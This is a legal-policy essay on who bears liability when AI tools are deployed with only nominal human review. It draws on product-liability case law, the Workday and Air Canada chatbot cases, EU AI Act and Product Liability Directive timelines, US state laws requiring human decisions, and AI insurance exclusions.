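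Claims against the developer often depend on product liability law, and American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. Under that law, a manufacturer generally has to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, within limits. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, despite evidence that it knew the gate got in the way of the factory's work. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to design safety features that a customer could not get around. Some other states are stricter on manufacturers when they could have foreseen the change.

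A manufacturer that is not liable for a product's design may still have a duty to warn users. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocer had removed the guard from a meat grinder that carried no warning against using it without one, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. The same New York court held that removing the guard did not automatically defeat a claim for failure to warn, since a manufacturer can learn after the sale how customers use its machines and can warn them cheaply. A jury dividing responsibility between the two companies assigned 5% to the manufacturer and 95% to the grocer.

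Drug makers can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor weighs the risks for each patient. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary defence. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man was paralysed after taking a polio vaccine at a mass clinic. A federal appeals court rejected the defence because Wyeth knew that no doctor would assess each patient there. The company had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine.

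*Davis* is the closest of these cases to the situation of a developer that knows its customers skip review. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that a clinician must check every draft, but its own logs show that most clinicians approve drafts within three seconds. The developer then has good reason to believe that they are not exercising the judgement it relies on. Its instruction would be a weak defence, especially if it could cheaply have blocked bulk approvals. In its 1998 restatement of product liability law, the American Law Institute likewise prefers a reasonable safer design to a warning.

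The developer would have a much stronger defence if it had given specific instructions and let clinicians replay the recording, and one customer had secretly ignored the rules. It can't stop a determined hospital from ordering staff to click faster, just as Reed-Prentice couldn't stop a factory from cutting a hole in the machine's safety gate.

If liability depended only on what a developer knew, developers would have a reason not to keep logs. Courts can avoid this by also holding developers responsible for what a reasonable developer would have discovered.

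### Workday and the employer's recruiters

Workday sells software that screens job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the rejections often came within minutes, frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

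American laws against job discrimination cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case against Workday proceed on the theory that employers had delegated some of their hiring to it. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her reasoning that, if the allegations are true, the software was taking part in decisions instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer used to filter out older applicants would not be an agent.

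In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, although many people apply more than once. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step was low.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California law in June 2026. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and Workday denies that it did.

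Whether Workday is liable could depend on how carefully recruiters check its software's recommendations. Chang argues that if recruiters almost never override the recommendations, the software's supplier is an agent, just as it would be if the software rejected people itself. If recruiters treat the recommendations as one input among several, the supplier generally isn't an agent. On this view, a supplier has a financial reason to want its customers to actually review the recommendations.

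The theory is hard to apply because an agent normally acts under someone else's control, and employers can't see how the software ranks people. Chang replies that employers can still override its results, change its settings or cancel the contract. An appeals court might not accept this. The theory also doesn't cover a developer that publishes an open-weight model for employers to run themselves. If a supplier is liable, an indemnity may require the employer to reimburse it.

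The Workday case also shows how hard it can be to trace harm. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that attorney–client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. A company that tests its software through its lawyers may therefore learn of a fault that the people it harmed can't prove.

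### Air Canada's chatbot

Deployers have had little success blaming the software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its actual policy excluded claims made after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct policy was on another page of the website, but the tribunal found that customers didn't have to check one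 page against another.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. That sum wouldn't pay for much monitoring. If the chatbot's error had cost 100 customers the same amount and only Moffatt had sued, Air Canada would have paid about 1.2% of their combined loss. Moffatt waited 15 months for the decision and had saved a screenshot of the chat, which many customers wouldn't think to do.

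### European law in December 2026

The AI Act's duties on human oversight do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These sections contain the rules on instructions for use, human oversight and deployers.

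Once the duties apply, a deployer will be able to cut its reviewers from 20 to five as long as those five meet the Act's standards for overseers and follow the developer's instructions. Five may be too few if the instructions require two people to check every refusal, but if they only recommend "appropriate oversight", a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. Fines for deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the money doesn't go to victims.

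Developers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they assess a high-risk system's dangers, and a developer that knows its customers skip review could hardly leave that out. Because separate rules for general-purpose models already apply to their developers, the Act for now places a heavier burden on developers than on deployers. This is close to the arrangement that never backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model.

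The new Product Liability Directive is due to apply within days. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it covers products put on the market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU recently corrected. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that older products stay under the previous rules unless a company substantially modifies them. That exception could matter for AI because developers update it often.

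Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many were not making progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI, even when they are not at fault. According to Inside Privacy, it also covers psychological harm. Reed Smith says companies can't exclude or limit their liability for software defects by contract. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it could help a patient injured by a wrong dose but not a customer who overpaid for a flight.

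An injured person can recover full compensation from the manufacturer even if someone else's failure contributed to the harm. If a defective AI tool writes the wrong dose in a note, and a hospital that has cut the time it spends checking notes misses the error, the developer can't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the hospital. It may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. The developer could still argue that its instructions required careful review and that the tool therefore wasn't defective. A court would have to consider both those instructions and how people could reasonably be expected to use the tool.

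A hospital that only uses the tool is not normally its manufacturer, though it can become one by substantially modifying the tool. The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) leaves claims based on contract or on the hospital's own fault to national law (recital 9). Patients therefore still need to prove that cutting the reviewers was careless and caused their injury.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped people harmed by AI systems. If a deployer of a high-risk system had failed to use or monitor it as instructed, a court could under certain conditions have presumed that the failure led to the AI's harmful output, and the deployer would have had to show otherwise. This presumption would have been especially useful against a hospital with no record of how long its reviewers spent on their reviews.

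### Laws that require a human decision

Some laws require a human to make certain decisions, and a company can violate them even if no one is harmed. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a physician or another qualified health professional deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer's software must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups.

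SB 1120, like the rules of Medicare's pilot, sets no minimum review time. California already allowed only licensed clinicians to issue medical denials when patients there accused Cigna's doctors of rejecting claims at about one a second. If that allegation is true, requiring a clinician did not ensure real review. SB 1120 also doesn't cover every patient, because federal law generally overrides state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage plans, such as those in the Lokken lawsuit, and for employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

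Arizona has gone further by requiring, since July 2026, that an insurer's medical director review each medical denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signed whatever the software suggested would break this rule, but regulators would need time stamps or second reviews to prove it.

A Dutch case suggests that courts can recognise nominal human review. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Uber told Dutch courts that its staff had reviewed decisions to remove drivers suspected of fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, since Uber had not shown otherwise, and treated the decisions as automated. The same approach could work elsewhere, because the company that claims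 to have reviewed a decision holds the records.

### What insurers cover

Insurance can undo the effect of liability on a deployer. In the simple model, a deployer that bears a quarter of the harm spends $18,300 on review and loses $20,000 to missed errors. If an insurer covered those losses for a flat premium, the deployer would save money by doing no review, and the insurer's payout would rise from $20,000 to $50,000. An insurer that could verify review might instead offer a discount of up to $30,000 for keeping it, and any discount above $18,300 would more than cover the cost of the review.

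Many insurers are starting to exclude AI instead of pricing it this way. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. One, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

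The exclusions are optional and apply to general liability policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber, property or professional policies may still cover some AI losses. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition clearly includes a chatbot, but insurers and customers could dispute whether a sepsis score is a "response".

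When an insurer excludes AI losses, a wealthy deployer has to bear them itself again, which gives it more reason to pay reviewers. The exclusion can have the opposite effect on a small company that one large claim would bankrupt, and it leaves that company's victims without an insurer to pay them. Fenwick's *End Silent AI* reports that some insurers are explicitly adding AI cover, though exclusions are more common.

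Some specialist insurers do examine the AI. Armilla, which began selling cover backed by Lloyd's underwriters in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and can pay out if the model's performance later drops. That rewards accuracy rather than careful review. No insurer appears to have published a premium that falls as human review increases. Insurers would need reliable data on missed errors to set one, and few deployers collect it.

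### Developer, deployer or both

The main argument for holding the developer liable is that it can fix a fault once for every customer. The developer usually has more money than a clinic or a toymaker, and it can compare how different customers use its product. But it can't hire reviewers for a hospital or see most of what happens there. If it had to pay for the harm caused by every careless customer, it would probably raise prices for careful ones too, and a hospital with no liability of its own would have less reason to check anything.

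The deployer knows its own patients or customers and decides how many reviewers to employ and how much time they get, so it can often prevent harm from a missing safeguard at the lowest cost. But it can't inspect how the AI was trained, and a small deployer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. If the developer bears none of the cost, it may also do less to make the AI safe, as in Laufer and colleagues' model.

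Making both the developer and the deployer liable deals with more of these problems, but it costs more. Each company may blame the other, both may buy insurance against the same accident, and a developer may refuse to supply small customers that couldn't pay their share of the damages. A victim could also spend years waiting for a court to divide responsibility.

The best arrangement is probably to let the victim recover full compensation from either the developer or the deployer, then make the two companies settle their shares. The European directive does part of this by preventing a manufacturer from citing the deployer's failure to reduce what it owes the victim. The deployer's share should be larger if it dropped a safeguard that the developer had specified clearly, and smaller if the developer knew that customers were routinely ignoring its instructions. Developers would then have a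 reason to write precise conditions and check whether customers met them, and deployers would have a reason to keep records of their reviews.
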